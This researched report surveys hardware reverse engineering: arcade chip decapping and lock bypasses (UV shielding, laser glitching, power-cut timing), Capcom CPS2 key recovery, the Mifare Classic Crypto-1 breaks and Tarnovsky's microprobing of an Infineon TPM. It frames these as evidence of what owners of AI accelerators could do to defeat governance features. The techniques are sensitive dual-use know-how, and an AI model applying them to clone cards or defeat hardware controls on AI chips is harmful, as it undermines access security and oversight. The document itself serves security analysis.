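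Four games by the Japanese developer Toaplan had no sound in MAME until late 2016. When Hackaday reported that a group had extracted the missing programs, commenters asked why nobody had just recorded the music. A MAME developer replied that the locked microcontroller ran a program that read the joysticks and coin slots and sent instructions to the separate chips that made the sound. A recording would have captured some of the program's output but not the rules that produced it.

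### A group with $575 in donations

CAPS0ff, which opened the Toaplan chips, is probably the biggest group opening chips for emulation, according to the Emulation General Wiki. Such groups often rely on donated arcade boards. CAPS0ff's public appeal, *Keep decapping going!*, raised $575 from eight people towards a goal of $2,690. By then the members had spent over $2,500 of their own money on equipment, acid, practice chips and custom circuit boards, not counting their time or the equipment they already owned.

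CAPS0ff's *Dump December* (2019) mentions chip 255 in the group's main series and chip C060 in another. These catalogue numbers suggest a rough total of just over 300 chips handled, though some yielded no program and others had yet to be worked on. The group recovered eight programs that December, which was a good month.

CAPS0ff has been unusually open about its failures. In January 2017 it published a list of 26 chips with problems (CAPS0ff, 2017). Its numbering had reached at least 227 by then, so about one chip in nine had a known problem, and the group was still working through them all. Corrosion had damaged the contact pads of two chips beyond repair. Scratches or surface damage had probably destroyed three memories. One chip had an unexpected layer, apparently silicone, and its wires broke while the group was removing it. Three others had a small wiring fault that the group could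 repair.

Several chips no longer responded on a pin needed to read them, and the group concluded that manufacturers had burned it out on purpose. At least one company's programming equipment offers this as an option. In a chip from the game Tatakae Big Fighter, described in CAPS0ff's *#4 is an NEC D8255A* (2016), someone had cut the connection to that pin inside the package. The group rebuilt the connection by hand with conductive glue and recovered the program. It later called the repair grueling and said it would have preferred professional bonding but couldn't afford it.

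### Locks that could be erased separately

The Toaplan chips stored their programs in EPROM. Each EPROM cell is a transistor with an extra gate buried in insulation. Programming the cell pushes electrons onto the buried gate, where they can stay for decades. Ultraviolet light erases the cell by giving the electrons enough energy to escape. Some EPROMs have a window in the package to let the light in. Manufacturers also sold the same silicon in cheaper opaque plastic, which blocked the light, so nobody could erase those chips.

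The lock on such a chip is often just another EPROM cell. While the cell holds its charge, the chip's circuits block the normal way of reading the program. Removing the package lets light reach and erase both the lock and the program. If the two are far enough apart, someone can shade the program, erase the lock and then read the chip with ordinary equipment. CAPS0ff did this with the Toaplan chips, so it never had to see individual bits.

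The hard part is finding the lock. The group usually bought practice chips of the same model, filled them with a known pattern, locked them and tried different places on the die. The group's posts from 2018 and 2019, including CAPS0ff's *Operation Wolf c-chip c-omplete!* (2018), show that some designs were much harder than others.

| Microcontroller | What made it difficult | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
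| Intel 87C51 | The lock lay close to the program, and a 32-byte key scrambled the output | Program and key recovered |
| Philips 87C52 | Many lock cells ran down a whole column beside the program | Program recovered with a very precise shield |
| PIC16F84 | Ultraviolet light erased the program but not the lock | Program recovered with a laser |
| Atmel AT89C51 | A failed attempt could erase the program | One of the first three was blank; the group read the others by different methods |
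| PIC16F57 | The process was much finer than any the group had handled | Shelved |

The Intel chip's scrambling added almost no protection. It combined each byte of the program with one byte of a key that repeated every 32 bytes. Programmers seldom fill a whole chip, and unused EPROM contains only ones, so the output there was the key with its bits inverted, over and over.

The Atmel chip's erase command clears the lock slightly before it clears the program, so cutting the power between the two leaves the chip unlocked with its program intact. This worked on one chip and failed on another, which the group later read with a laser.

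Laser light frees electrons in silicon and can briefly make a transistor conduct when it should be off. On the PIC16F84, the group found a small region where the light seemed to turn every configuration bit to one, the unlocked setting. They first succeeded with a laser pointer. The attack can be done in a home lab, and because it erases neither the lock nor the program, the two don't need to be separated on the chip.

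A reading that repeats exactly may still be wrong. CAPS0ff's *February laser glitching w/ P87C52EBPN and more* (2021) describes a game for which the group had no practice chips. It worked directly on the target chip, partly because a replacement board cost only about $60. The group soon extracted two different programs from the chip, each identical on every read. A checking script showed that both were wrong, with one or two bits stuck in every byte. More searching produced a version that passed the checks and contained readable text.

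The PIC16F57 had arrived in May 2018 in a batch of eight chips that the sender believed were all an older model. The group read the other seven and put this one aside "in lieu of easier targets". We can infer little from this about how well the chip was protected, since the group had plenty of older chips to work on and no particular reason to persist.

The group nearly lost other chips. One cracked after cooling too fast, and the group got a good copy shortly before it stopped working. Another, from a gambling machine, corroded during cleaning. The group thought a focused ion beam (FIB) would make the repair fairly simple, but had no access to one.

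### Volunteers who read bits by eye

CAPS0ff could photograph programs stored in mask ROM, but someone still had to transcribe the photographs into ones and zeros. Linux Journal's *Introducing the CAPS0ff Project* describes a website that showed visitors small pieces of a chip and asked them to type in the bits. The group called these volunteers its typing monkeys. Andrew Gardner wrote the original software, and McMaster later modified it.

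The biggest job was a set of Fujitsu processors that did calculations for Sega's 3D games. The quality of the transcriptions fell as the work went on. CAPS0ff's *Sega 315-5XXX ULAs* (2017) explains that the chips came in two versions, one with slightly smaller features, and that the group had photographed both at the same magnification. On the smaller version, a bit and a speck of dust could both look like a white blob. The group rephotographed those chips at 100× instead of 20×, which showed the bits as little plus signs but made the pictures much harder to stitch together. Even a shrink too small to notice at first could therefore spoil a working process. The recovered programs helped make two Sega games, Star Wars Arcade and Wing War, fully playable in MAME.

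Reading a chip can still go wrong after it has been opened, as happened in a smaller project. The Taito game Great Swordsman has two NEC microcontrollers with no lock, but someone had apparently damaged the pin needed to read them. The group's early photographs gave about 100 wrong bits out of 8,192. The group shelved the project, then opened a second set of chips in 2020 and got better pictures. Volunteers made about three transcriptions of each chip, and the group rechecked the places where the transcriptions differed.

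The result still didn't make sense as a program. According to CAPS0ff's *If at first you don't succeed boil it in acid* (2020), the group had the bits in the wrong order and was also using a disassembler for a slightly different processor. It already had a correct copy of one chip's program, because the damaged pin had worked once or twice before failing, but the copy looked so unlike the transcription that nobody trusted it. Once the group corrected the bit order, the two matched exactly.

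Volunteers' patience is limited too. In April 2020 the group asked people on the same website to proofread scans of the source code for the Furby, a talking toy. It wanted 891 submissions, three for each of 297 pages. It got 744 in about a week before interest faded, and then took the site down. Many people will help for a few evenings, but one or two usually did the decoding. One volunteer, Nathan Gilbert, worked out the bit order of a Texas Instruments chip after noticing that two chips from the same game, Flying Shark, held nearly identical programs, but one had an extra piece inserted. The insertion pushed the rest of the program to higher addresses, which showed how addresses ran across the die.

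### The Taito C-Chip

CAPS0ff struggled longest with the C-Chip, a module that Taito put in several arcade games. It has four dies in one package: a microcontroller, an EPROM with the game's secret program, working memory, and a custom chip that connects the module to the game's main processor. The group had been working on it for a while when it reported its progress in October 2017.

The group first looked for a way to extract the secret program that would leave the module working. The microcontroller's boot ROM was mask ROM, so the group photographed it and read the code, which included a test mode with an unlock command. If the main processor sent the correct 128-byte key, the module would copy the secret program into memory that the main processor could read. The boot ROM also held the key, which the module used for comparison.

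They didn't know how fast to send the key. But a failed attempt returned the number of correct bytes, so they could adjust the delay for one byte at a time until the whole key got through. They tested this in MAME, where it worked even if their guess about the processors' relative speeds was off by a factor of ten.

It failed on a real board, where the module entered the test mode and then stopped communicating. The group suspected that an instruction at the start of the test mode changed a setting on the custom chip and cut the link between the processors. The emulator presumably lacked this behaviour, because nobody knew about it. A successful test in an emulator could show that the group had read the boot ROM correctly, but not that it understood the rest of the module.

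Next the group tried to read the EPROM directly. It was an ordinary memory die with no lock of its own, so only the package protected it. They cut out that part of the module, mounted it on a custom board and attached new wires by hand. The connections were unreliable, and one of the address lines didn't connect at all. Each address line doubles the number of locations that can be read, so losing one left them with half the program.

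In March 2018 the preservationists gave up on keeping the module working. They removed the custom chip, which exposed circuit tracks that also led to the EPROM. The tracks were only 0.15 millimetres wide, but a patient person could solder to them. Each module took about three hours. On the first attempt, with the game Volfied, a stray bit of solder shorted the power supply, but they then managed to read out the program. They went on to do the same for Superman, Bonze Adventure and Rainbow Islands.

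Operation Wolf was a common game, but the group had used up all its Operation Wolf chips in earlier experiments. A donor sent another, but it contained the program for Superman, perhaps because someone had swapped parts while trying to repair the board. The donor then found one with its original sticker. By August 2018 the group had wired up seven modules and recovered six different programs.

One rare game remained, an extra version of Rainbow Islands. Kevin Eshbach donated a chip, which sat in storage for months while the group hoped to find a way to read it without destroying it. In July 2019 they successfully read it using the old method. MAME's developers had already written a replacement for the chip's program by watching how the game behaved, and the real program matched the data they had predicted.

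Nearly two years had passed since the first report, though the group took only about five months to find the method that worked. They did everything with home-lab tools, apart from an X-ray that someone else had taken. The group never reported opening a real module with the 128-byte key.

### Capcom's disappearing keys

Capcom released its Play System 2 (CPS2) in 1993, after pirates had freely copied the previous system's games, especially Street Fighter II. Capcom encrypted the instructions in each CPS2 game and kept the key in battery-powered memory on the game board. If the battery ran out, the key was lost and the game would never run again. Albertini notes in *Preserving arcade games* (2014) that the manual didn't mention the battery and that opening the case voided the warranty.

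Later boards also had a small six-pin connector with no apparent use. People who experimented with it found that it disabled the board, as a dead battery did. Hackaday's *Revealing Capcom's Custom Silicon Security* guessed that it was meant for a switch that would detect when the case was opened.

Nobody made progress for about six years, and the first successful attack was through software. Albertini, who took part, says that a hacker called Razoola switched a game's hidden debugger back on in November 1999, then found that parts of the memory were unencrypted. Razoola could put a small program there and have the board run it. Capcom had also made a mistake in how the processor read memory, which let a program read nearby code in decrypted form. By January 2001 the team was copying whole games out through the joystick port. The Register's *CPS2 arcade encryption smashed* (2001) noted that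 the algorithm itself was still unbroken.

This attack ran on a working board with power and with its key in place, so the battery and the connector made no difference. Self-erasing memory protects a key from someone who disturbs the memory, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can make the processor output what it has decrypted.

Breaking the cipher took another six years. *CPS-2 Encryption*, by Leaman, Naive and colleagues, describes two Feistel networks of four rounds each. A Feistel network splits a number in half and repeatedly scrambles one half using the other half and the key. The cipher's output depends on a 64-bit key, the 16-bit instruction and the lower 16 bits of its address. A complete table for one game therefore has 2^32 entries of two bytes, or about eight gigabytes. Albertini's team estimated that collecting it would take 200 years. Charles MacDonald, who joined in 2005,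 built a device that collected it in 17 hours.

With MacDonald's data, Andreas Naive and Nicola Salmoria worked out the algorithm in 2007. A decrypted European version of a game could then reveal the key to a rare Japanese one. David Haywood, another MAME contributor, later found a way to get the key from the encrypted program alone, and none of this work required opening a chip.

Owners of dead boards could install a decrypted copy of the game, but this was complicated because a board without its key also moves its video and sound controls to different addresses. Razoola discovered this by sacrificing a donated working board. Owners still couldn't put the original key back, because nobody knew where on the board it went or how Capcom had loaded it.

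Eduardo Cruz, who writes the ArcadeHacker blog, found the answer by examining the silicon. Cruz and collaborators had already restored two earlier Capcom systems, including one whose batteries often lasted more than 20 years, according to ArcadeHacker's *CPS1 Project Update* (2015). CPS2 was harder to trace. *A journey into Capcom's CPS2 silicon* (ArcadeHacker, 2017) counts up to 11 custom chips, all with Capcom's logo and no public documentation. Every custom chip on the game board received battery power, which Cruz took to be a deliberate attempt to hide the one that mattered.

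The project opened and identified all 11. The unexplained connector led to a chip called DL-1827, which, under the microscope, turned out only to pass the connector's signals on to its neighbour, DL-1525. DL-1525 contained the main processor and a chain of 158 one-bit registers, which held some settings and the keys that had seemed likely to be in DL-1827. The connector was a way to load keys, probably for Capcom's convenience in production and repair, and disturbing it could wipe the registers. Hackaday's *Cracking The Case Of Capcom's CPS2 Security* credits the understanding of this last step to Cruz's earlier work on the chips.

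ArcadeHacker's *Capcom CPS2 Security Programming Guide* announced in September 2016, after almost two years' work by a small group, that owners could write the original keys back with an inexpensive hobby circuit board. One owner deliberately wiped a key as an experiment, spent a week failing to restore three boards, and eventually got all of them running. RetroRGB describes a later add-on that writes the key every time the machine starts, so the battery is no longer needed to preserve it.

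Cruz's team had several advantages that an attacker on a modern chip would not. DL-1525 has only three layers of metal, and its features are about 700 nanometres, large enough to see easily with a light microscope. Spare chips were easy to get. ArcadeHacker's *Capcom CPS1 B21 chips in the wild* (2018) reports buying unused DL-1525s from a Chinese reseller in 2017, and describes a seller listing at least 86,000 of an earlier Capcom chip. Cruz doesn't describe any sensor that would erase the key if someone opened the package, a feature of some later security chips.

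Sega used a similar design in which a battery-backed processor module held the key. Cruz began studying it in January 2015, and the project succeeded in June 2018. The key was 8,192 bytes long, but most of it came from a formula. In 2007 the MAME developer Aaron Giles reported that the formula gave the lower six bits of all but four bytes. In Sega's earlier version, running the built-in check on a restored key erased the key.

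Capcom's tamper response partly worked. There is no sign that anyone recovered a key from a dead board or read one directly from the registers of a live one. Neither was necessary, because every board with the same game for the same region used the same key, so the team could ruin a few boards while it learned. Capcom still got most of what it wanted, since the first decrypted games appeared only towards the end of the system's commercial life, though the company released one more game in December 2003.

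Even a different key for every board would not have protected CPS2. Haywood's method needed only the encrypted program, which an owner could still copy from the board's ordinary memory chips after the board had lost its key.

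## A secret cipher recovered from a transit card: Mifare Classic

The hobbyists who broke Capcom's CPS2 cipher worked it out from its inputs and outputs, without looking at the circuit. In 2007 Karsten Nohl, a doctoral student at the University of Virginia, studied the circuit itself with two partners from Berlin's Chaos Computer Club, Henryk Plötz and a hacker known as Starbug. They photographed the chip in a transit card layer by layer and rebuilt most of its secret cipher from the pictures. Nohl, Evans and colleagues describe the work in *Reverse-Engineering a Cryptographic RFID Tag*, presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2008.

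Reading logic is harder than reading a mask ROM because someone has to work out what thousands of small circuits do and how they connect.

### What the card did

Mifare Classic is a plastic card with a small chip powered by a reader's radio field. Philips, whose chip business later became the separate company NXP, introduced it in 1994. Passengers in London and Boston paid fares with the card, and it opened doors at offices, government buildings and military sites. *Dismantling MIFARE Classic* (Garcia, de Koning Gans et al., 2008) puts the number in use at about 200 million, or 85% of the market for contactless smart cards. The Netherlands was introducing it in a $3 billion national fare system, according to a University of Virginia news release (2008).

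The chip stores a little data, such as a traveller's balance, in sections, each with its own secret keys. Before a reader can use a section, the card sends the reader a random number called a challenge. The reader has to send back an encrypted answer that only someone with the key can produce, and the card then proves in the same way that it has the key too. Someone who records the exchange can't simply replay it later, because the next challenge should be different.

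The encryption relied on a cipher, a procedure for scrambling data, called Crypto-1. The key is the number that makes one card's scrambling different from another's. Operators could give every card its own keys, but all the cards and readers contained the same cipher, whose design Philips never published. People had uncovered other secret ciphers by disassembling the software that ran them, but Crypto-1 was apparently available only as a circuit.

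### From card to gates

The team dissolved the plastic in acetone, which took about half an hour and left a bare chip of roughly one square millimetre. The chip had six layers: a cover, three layers of wiring, a layer showing the logic, and the transistors at the bottom. They polished the layers away because they found polishing easier to control than etching. Very fine sandpaper was good enough. The conference slides *Secret Algorithms in Hardware* (Nohl, 2008) quote Starbug as saying that the job can be done "on your kitchen table".

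The main difficulty was keeping the chip level. The layers are so close together that a slightly tilted chip loses parts of several at once. Setting the chip in a block of plastic reduced the tilt but didn't eliminate it, so the team took several sets of pictures, each showing parts of different layers, and adapted its software to assemble complete layers from them.

They used an ordinary optical microscope at 500× magnification and a one-megapixel camera, which together cost less than $1,000. Each picture covered an area about a tenth of a millimetre across, so each layer needed at least a hundred pictures. They stitched these together with Hugin, a panorama program that die photographers also use.

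The next step was to recognise the gates, which are small groups of transistors that each perform one logical operation. An AND gate, for example, outputs a one only if all its inputs are ones. Chip designers usually copy gates from a library of standard designs. The Mifare chip had several thousand gates but only about 70 types, so the team had to understand about 70 shapes.

Software found the copies of each gate by template matching. A person marked one example of a gate, and the program compared it with every part of the picture, rotating and mirroring it as well. The comparison ignored differences in brightness because polishing had left the chip unevenly coloured. The program looked for the largest gates first, since a large gate can contain a smaller one that would otherwise be counted separately. It searched the whole chip in under ten minutes. The team then worked out by hand what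 each type of gate did.

### Finding the cipher and tracing its wires

The team could have traced the entire chip but only wanted the cipher. The key was known to be 48 bits long, so the cipher needed a register, a row of one-bit stores, with at least 48 places. It also needed many XOR gates, which output a one when their two inputs differ. The team found both in one corner of the chip. A nearby circuit had an output but no input, and looked like a random number generator.

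The cryptographic circuits took up about as much space as 400 simple gates, while the smallest known version of AES, a widely used public cipher, needed 3,400.

The team traced about 1,500 connections by hand across all the layers. The work was slow and led to mistakes, which they caught by checking it more than once and by testing whether the result behaved like a cipher. For instance, parts of the circuit should have produced ones and zeros equally often, so a part that didn't had probably been copied wrongly. They later wrote software that found over 95% of the metal connections correctly, but tested it only on this chip.

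The team hadn't traced the cipher's control circuits in the photographs, so they didn't know the order in which the key and the card's identity number entered the cipher. They worked it out with a programmable card reader. When they changed the key and the identity number together in certain ways, the card still accepted the reader, and they inferred the order from which changes worked.

By the standards of the capability floor, this was home-lab work. According to the University of Virginia release, professional firms charged $100,000 to $500,000 to analyse a chip in this way. Comparing that with the $1,000 is a little unfair, because the $1,000 covers only equipment and the firms' price includes skilled labour. Nohl and colleagues don't report how many hours they spent or how many chips they ruined. They were also lucky that the chip had no tamper protection and that nobody had tried to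 disguise its circuit.

### Why exposure was fatal

Crypto-1 starts by loading the key into its 48-bit register. At each clock tick, the bits move along one place, and the XOR of 18 of them fills the empty position. The cipher also mixes in the card's identity number and the challenges as the bits move. A second circuit, the filter, computes one bit of keystream from 20 of the register's bits. The card encrypts each bit of data by XORing it with a bit of keystream, and the reader, which has the same key, generates the same keystream to decrypt it.

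The first problem is that the key is only 48 bits long. That allows about 281 trillion possible keys, and anyone who knows the cipher can try them all against a recorded exchange. Nohl and colleagues programmed the cipher into FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user can configure, and calculated that 64 of them would try every key in under 50 minutes. Such a cluster would cost $100,000, according to Nohl's slides. At the same speed, a 64-bit key would take about six years and a 128-bit key more than 10^20 years.

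The card's random number generator was also weak. It had only 16 bits, so it repeated after 65,535 values, or about 0.6 seconds, and it restarted from the same value whenever the card was powered up. An attacker who controlled the timing could therefore make the card issue the same challenge every time. De Koning Gans, Hoepman and Garcia used this weakness to recover secret data from a card before they knew how the cipher worked (*A Practical Attack on the MIFARE Classic*, 2008). Keeping Crypto-1 secret had therefore not fully protected the cards that used it.

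Predictable challenges also let an attacker do most of the computing in advance. Crypto-1 mixes the key with the identity number so simply that a table calculated for one card works for all of them. A full table would fill 1,500 terabytes, but a compressed form called a rainbow table needs only a few terabytes. With such a table, Nohl and colleagues expected to find a card's key within minutes, cheaply enough to make even bus tickets worth attacking.

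When Nohl and Plötz presented their work in Berlin in December 2007, they didn't say what the cipher's filter did. Garcia and colleagues at Radboud University in Nijmegen worked it out by March 2008 without opening a chip. Using a home-made device that cost about €40 and could impersonate any card, they put the cipher into chosen states, changed one bit at a time and watched whether the reader's output changed. They also guessed much of the filter's structure from Hitag2, a similar NXP cipher whose description was already on the internet. The Radboud group acknowledges that the Berlin talk was a great stimulus, so the two efforts weren't fully independent.

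The filter has a serious flaw. All 20 of its inputs come from odd-numbered places in the register, so an attacker can work on the odd and even places separately. Instead of searching through 281 trillion keys, the attacker can make two lists of about half a million entries, which a computer can sort and match almost at once.

Those attacks needed a genuine reader or a recording of its communication with a card. In 2009 Garcia, van Rossum and colleagues described attacks that needed neither in *Wirelessly Pickpocketing a Mifare Classic Card*. They exploited the card's error messages and the way it encrypted its check bits. If the attacker already knew one key on a card, recovering each of the others took under a second. Most operators had made this easy by leaving factory keys in unused sections or using the same key on every card.

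| Attack | What the attacker needs | Time to find a key |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every key (Nohl and colleagues) | Two recorded exchanges and 64 FPGAs | Under 50 minutes |
| Rainbow tables (Nohl and colleagues) | Two replies from a genuine reader and a few terabytes of tables | Minutes |
| Splitting the register (Garcia and colleagues, 2008) | One or two attempts with a genuine reader | Under a second |
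| Card only (Garcia and colleagues, 2009) | The card and one of its keys | Under a second for each further key |

### Hidden circuits and sound ciphers

The Mifare case involved two separate failures. The design didn't stay secret, and the cipher wasn't strong enough to survive without secrecy.

Chip makers can make the first failure less likely. Nohl's slides discuss scattering the gates, adding dummy gates and building a chip that destroys itself when someone opens it. Nohl expected automated tools to cope with scattered gates, and thought dummy gates would make the work harder but not impossible. A self-destructing chip might protect its key by erasing its memory, but this doesn't protect the circuit, which remains in the silicon and in every other copy of the chip. Small features are a better obstacle, because the gates on current processes are far too small for Nohl's microscope.

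The second failure was avoidable. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A card using AES with a 128-bit key would have met that standard, because an owner who photographed every gate would still have faced the 10^20-year search for the key.

Philips had reasons for choosing a weaker cipher. AES did not exist when it designed the card, and a strong cipher would have needed more silicon in a product that sold for about 50 cents. Cards with established ciphers cost at least twice as much. Nohl and colleagues were unsure whether any cipher as small as Crypto-1 could be secure, but they showed that a 64-bit cipher with much better random numbers would have fit in the same space as Crypto-1 and its random number generator. Outside reviewers would probably have pointed this out if Philips had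 let them see the design.

The public didn't learn how Crypto-1 worked for more than a decade, and Nohl concedes in the slides that obscurity adds some security in the short run. But competitors seem to have learned the design much sooner. Teuwen (2024), in *MIFARE Classic*, points to a 2001 patent application by the Chinese chip maker Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics that appears to describe the Crypto-1 protocol. Fudan had a compatible chip by 2004, according to the timeline in Teuwen's (2024) talk *Breaking MIFARE Classic in 2024*. The operators who relied on the card were thus among the last to learn how weak it was. The security writer Bruce Schneier saw this as the main harm. In *Why Being Open about Security Makes Us All Safer* (2008), he argued that companies make security only as good as their customers know to ask for, and that NXP's customers hadn't known how to judge it.

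It is safest to assume that an accelerator's owner will eventually have the circuit diagram of any governance feature on it. The Mifare work is weaker evidence that the owner could also get the keys. The cipher was so weak that researchers could calculate the keys, so nobody read one from a die.

### NXP's attempt to stop publication

The Radboud researchers told the Dutch government and NXP about their attack in confidence in March 2008. They planned to publish the details at a conference in October and sent NXP the paper in June. In early July NXP asked a court in Arnhem to forbid the university and Bart Jacobs, the professor who led the group, from publishing it.

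NXP argued that the paper would help criminals enter buildings and travel free, and would cause considerable damage. Fred Rausch, a director at NXP, said the company had wanted to prevent large-scale cloning and needed time for extra security measures (DutchNews' *Researchers can publish NXP chip exposé*, 2008). The concern was reasonable, because nobody can repair the circuit in a card that has already been issued. NXP itself estimated that some customers would need years to change their systems.

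The judge ruled for the university on 18 July. EDRi's *University researcher may publish their findings on NXP Mifare chip* (2008) explains that a ban would have violated the researchers' freedom of expression under Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The convention allows such limits only when a pressing social need is convincingly shown. According to *Krakers ov chipkaart mogen publiceren* (2008), in the Dutch trade magazine Computable, the judge wasn't persuaded that publication would create a security risk in the short term, and thought it would help people protect themselves. The judge also held NXP responsible for any damage it suffered, because that damage came from making and selling a defective chip.

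The ruling was preliminary, and the judge gave weight to the care the university had taken, so a researcher who published without warning might have fared worse. Because the Radboud group hadn't opened a chip, the case offers less guidance than Atari's on whether someone may take a chip apart to learn how it works.

### What became of the cards

Mifare Classic stayed in use after its cipher was discredited. By early 2014 the Dutch fare system had moved to a newer version of the card, which generated better random numbers but still used Crypto-1. The system's operators were blocking a few dozen manipulated cards a day, and fraud was lower than with paper tickets. Transit operators can compare a card's balance with central records, so a cloned card may work for only a short time. A door lock that doesn't consult a central system lacks this protection.

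Meijer and Verdult (2015) soon broke the improved cards too, in *Ciphertext-only Cryptanalysis on Hardened Mifare Classic Cards*, and noted that Mifare Classic was still the most widely deployed contactless smart card in the world. Better random numbers had stopped some of the earlier attacks, but other weaknesses were part of Crypto-1 itself, and NXP couldn't remove them without making the new cards incompatible with existing readers.

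Teuwen found that the card was still very popular in 2024, because replacing the systems built around it is expensive. Around 2020, Fudan had released a version that resisted every known attack requiring only the card. Teuwen discovered that this version had a backdoor protected by its own key, and recovered that key. Anyone with it could get all the user's keys from a card within minutes. Older cards had a similar backdoor, and those from several manufacturers shared one key.

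## One researcher against a certified security chip: Tarnovsky and Infineon

The Mifare researchers could calculate the card's keys because its cipher was weak. If the cipher is sound, an attacker has to extract the key from a chip designed to prevent that. In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran Flylogic, a small chip-security firm in California, told the Black Hat DC conference that he had reached the data inside such a chip, made by the German company Infineon.

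The chip belonged to the SLE 66 family, small processors with their own memory that Infineon designed for smart cards. Infineon also built its trusted platform modules (TPMs) from this family. A TPM is a security chip in a PC that holds keys, such as those that unlock an encrypted disk. In an Associated Press story, *Security chip that does encryption in PCs hacked*, Robertson (2010) cites an estimate that as many as 100 million computers had a TPM. Related Infineon chips were in satellite-television equipment, phones and Microsoft's Xbox 360.

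### From satellite television to security chips

Tarnovsky learned the trade in pay television, where each subscriber had a smart card that unlocked the channels. Pirates altered the cards to get channels free, and the broadcasters sent signals that disabled the altered cards. *From the Eye of a Legal Storm, Murdoch's Satellite-TV Hacker Tells All*, Zetter's 2008 profile for Wired, traces his career from a Pentagon communications centre through piracy to work against it. According to a passage from the profile quoted in Slashdot's *Satellite TV Hacker Tells His Story*, he accepted an offer of $20,000 to fix disabled pirate cards while working full-time as a software engineer for a semiconductor company.

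NDS, the Murdoch company whose countermeasures he had been defeating, hired him in 1997, according to Chambliss (2002). In *Security Failures In Secure Devices* (2008), he lists ten years of anti-piracy work, chip design and reverse engineering there. Coding Horror's *Revisiting the Black Sunday Hack* credits him with a countermeasure that by some estimates destroyed 100,000 pirate cards in one evening. NDS fired him in 2007. A rival had accused NDS of using him to sabotage its cards, but in 2008 a jury largely cleared NDS, finding it responsible for one incident and awarding $1,500.

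By then Tarnovsky had his own lab. In *What The Hell Is Inside There?*, a 2009 survey of smart-card chips, he dismissed an older generation of chips from Infineon and two competitors as easy to probe. The SLE 66PE, the line he attacked next, was among the newer chips that had replaced them.

### What stood in the way

Redmondmag's *Black Hat* (2010), the fullest account of the talk, quotes Tarnovsky praising the chip's layered security: "It's like Fort Knox in there." The outermost layer was a mesh of microscopic wires over the whole chip, and breaking its circuits would disable the chip. Infineon (2005) had described its TPM's shield as active, with random data running through it. Other sensors detected light, which should never reach a chip inside its package.

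The memories were also encrypted, so anyone who read one would get scrambled data. The chip's software contained traps, and Tarnovsky told Robertson that it was "like a ticking time bomb if you don't do something right." Size was another obstacle. In his slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), Tarnovsky warns of features under 220 nanometres and at least four layers of metal on chips of the time. A good optical microscope can still make out features of that size, but working on them requires finer tools.

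### Watching a chip that is running

The people who read the Game Boy's boot ROM and the Mifare cipher photographed unpowered chips. An unpowered chip can't react to what is done to it, and if one is ruined, it can be replaced with another copy. But a photograph shows only what is fixed in the chip's structure. Even a perfect photograph of encrypted memory yields encrypted data, and a photograph can't show a value that exists only while the chip is calculating.

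A chip has to decrypt its program before running it. The SLE 66's processing core therefore ran unencrypted instructions, although the rest of the chip kept its data encrypted. Tarnovsky got past the mesh without setting it off, touched a very fine needle to the internal wiring that carries data to the core, and could then record everything that passed through. Capcom's CPS2 boards had the same weakness, but attackers could exploit it with software.

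A Cambridge lecture, *Tamper resistance and hardware security* (2010), calls this kind of observation microprobing and distinguishes it from reverse engineering, which recovers a chip's structure. Tarnovsky did both. He stripped and photographed dead chips to make a map, then used the map to plan his way into an intact one.

Working on a live chip leaves much less room for error. The attacker has to cut into it without disabling it or triggering its defences. If each chip holds a different secret, a mistake may destroy the only copy. Practising on other chips helps, but it can't bring back a secret that has been destroyed.

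### Time, chips and money

According to most reports, the work took six months, but Wilson (2010), in *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip*, reports nine. Nobody published how many chips Tarnovsky used, but he told Wilson that he had gone through many chips and needles. He had bought the chips in bulk for pennies each. Once he had worked out the technique, he said, he could get into another chip in six or seven hours.

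Reports of the equipment's cost are harder to reconcile. The essential instrument was a focused ion beam (FIB). A contemporary report reposted by Xakep (2010), a Russian computer-security magazine, says Tarnovsky owned one and that such a machine cost $250,000 used. A summary on LinuxSecurity puts the microscope at around $70,000, and Wilson quotes a rate of $350 an hour for electron-microscope time. Redmondmag gives a figure of about $200,000 for having the whole job done commercially. Some of these figures may refer to different instruments. At Wilson's hourly rate, the six or seven hours needed for each further chip would cost at most about $2,450.

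If Xakep's report is right, the work belongs at the third level of equipment, the owned instrument. But Tarnovsky advises in his slides finding "access to" a FIB, so someone with his skill could presumably have rented one.

Tarnovsky was a professional, not a casual hobbyist. He had been paid for more than a decade to break and design security chips, and breaking them was now his business. Even Hackaday (2010), whose readers build and dismantle electronics for fun, called the method "wicked-hard". But he ran a small firm and had no state backing, so the result still counts towards the capability floor.

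The evidence comes mainly from Tarnovsky himself. He said he had copied almost all the code from a TPM and data from licensing chips used with the Xbox 360. He said he could get every key on the chips, but still had questions about how they worked. In its public response, Infineon didn't deny that the attack was possible, which makes his central claim credible.

### Infineon's reply

According to Tarnovsky, Infineon first told him that what he had done was impossible, then went quiet when he sent video and code. Publicly, the company said it had known from its own testing that this type of attack could work. That claim is plausible. Peter Laackmann and Marcus Janke had studied smart cards independently for ten years, starting in 1989, when Infineon recruited them. Their slides, *25 Jahre Chipkarten-Angriffe*, describe leading an internal group of "hackers" whose tasks included working out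 how amateurs might reproduce expensive attacks.

Infineon argued that the risk was manageable because independent tests had found the attack required a very high level of skill. Joerg Borchert, a vice president at the company, added that "you are just attacking one computer." The Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard, said it had never claimed that a physical attack was impossible for someone with enough time, equipment, knowledge and money.

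The need for physical possession protects a PC's owner against a remote thief, but it is no barrier when the owner is the attacker, as with a pay-TV subscriber or a maker of unlicensed Xbox accessories. The owner of an AI accelerator who wants to defeat a governance feature is in the same position.

Infineon was right that the skill was rare. Tarnovsky said that the attack wasn't easy, but that most of the time had gone into learning, and "once you know what to do, it's not incredibly hard." At DEF CON in 2012 he presented *Attacking TPM Part 2*, an analysis of a TPM from another manufacturer, STMicroelectronics. By April 2013 he was a vice president at the security consultancy IOActive, according to its announcement of a talk that month. iTnews' *Ion beam used to wiretap secure chips* describes a different way of reading data from a running chip, which IOActive and Berlin's Technical University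 demonstrated on a low-security part. The researchers believed it would also work on highly secure ones. This is only modest evidence that the skill was spreading, because Tarnovsky's own employer did part of the work.

Borchert's point about a single computer holds when every chip has its own key, because a thousand chips at six and a half hours each would take one person more than three working years. It doesn't hold for anything that many chips share, such as the manufacturer's code. Redmondmag noted that a copy of that code could be used to make counterfeits, possibly with backdoors. Tarnovsky thought the attack would also let someone produce Xbox accessories without paying Microsoft for a licence.

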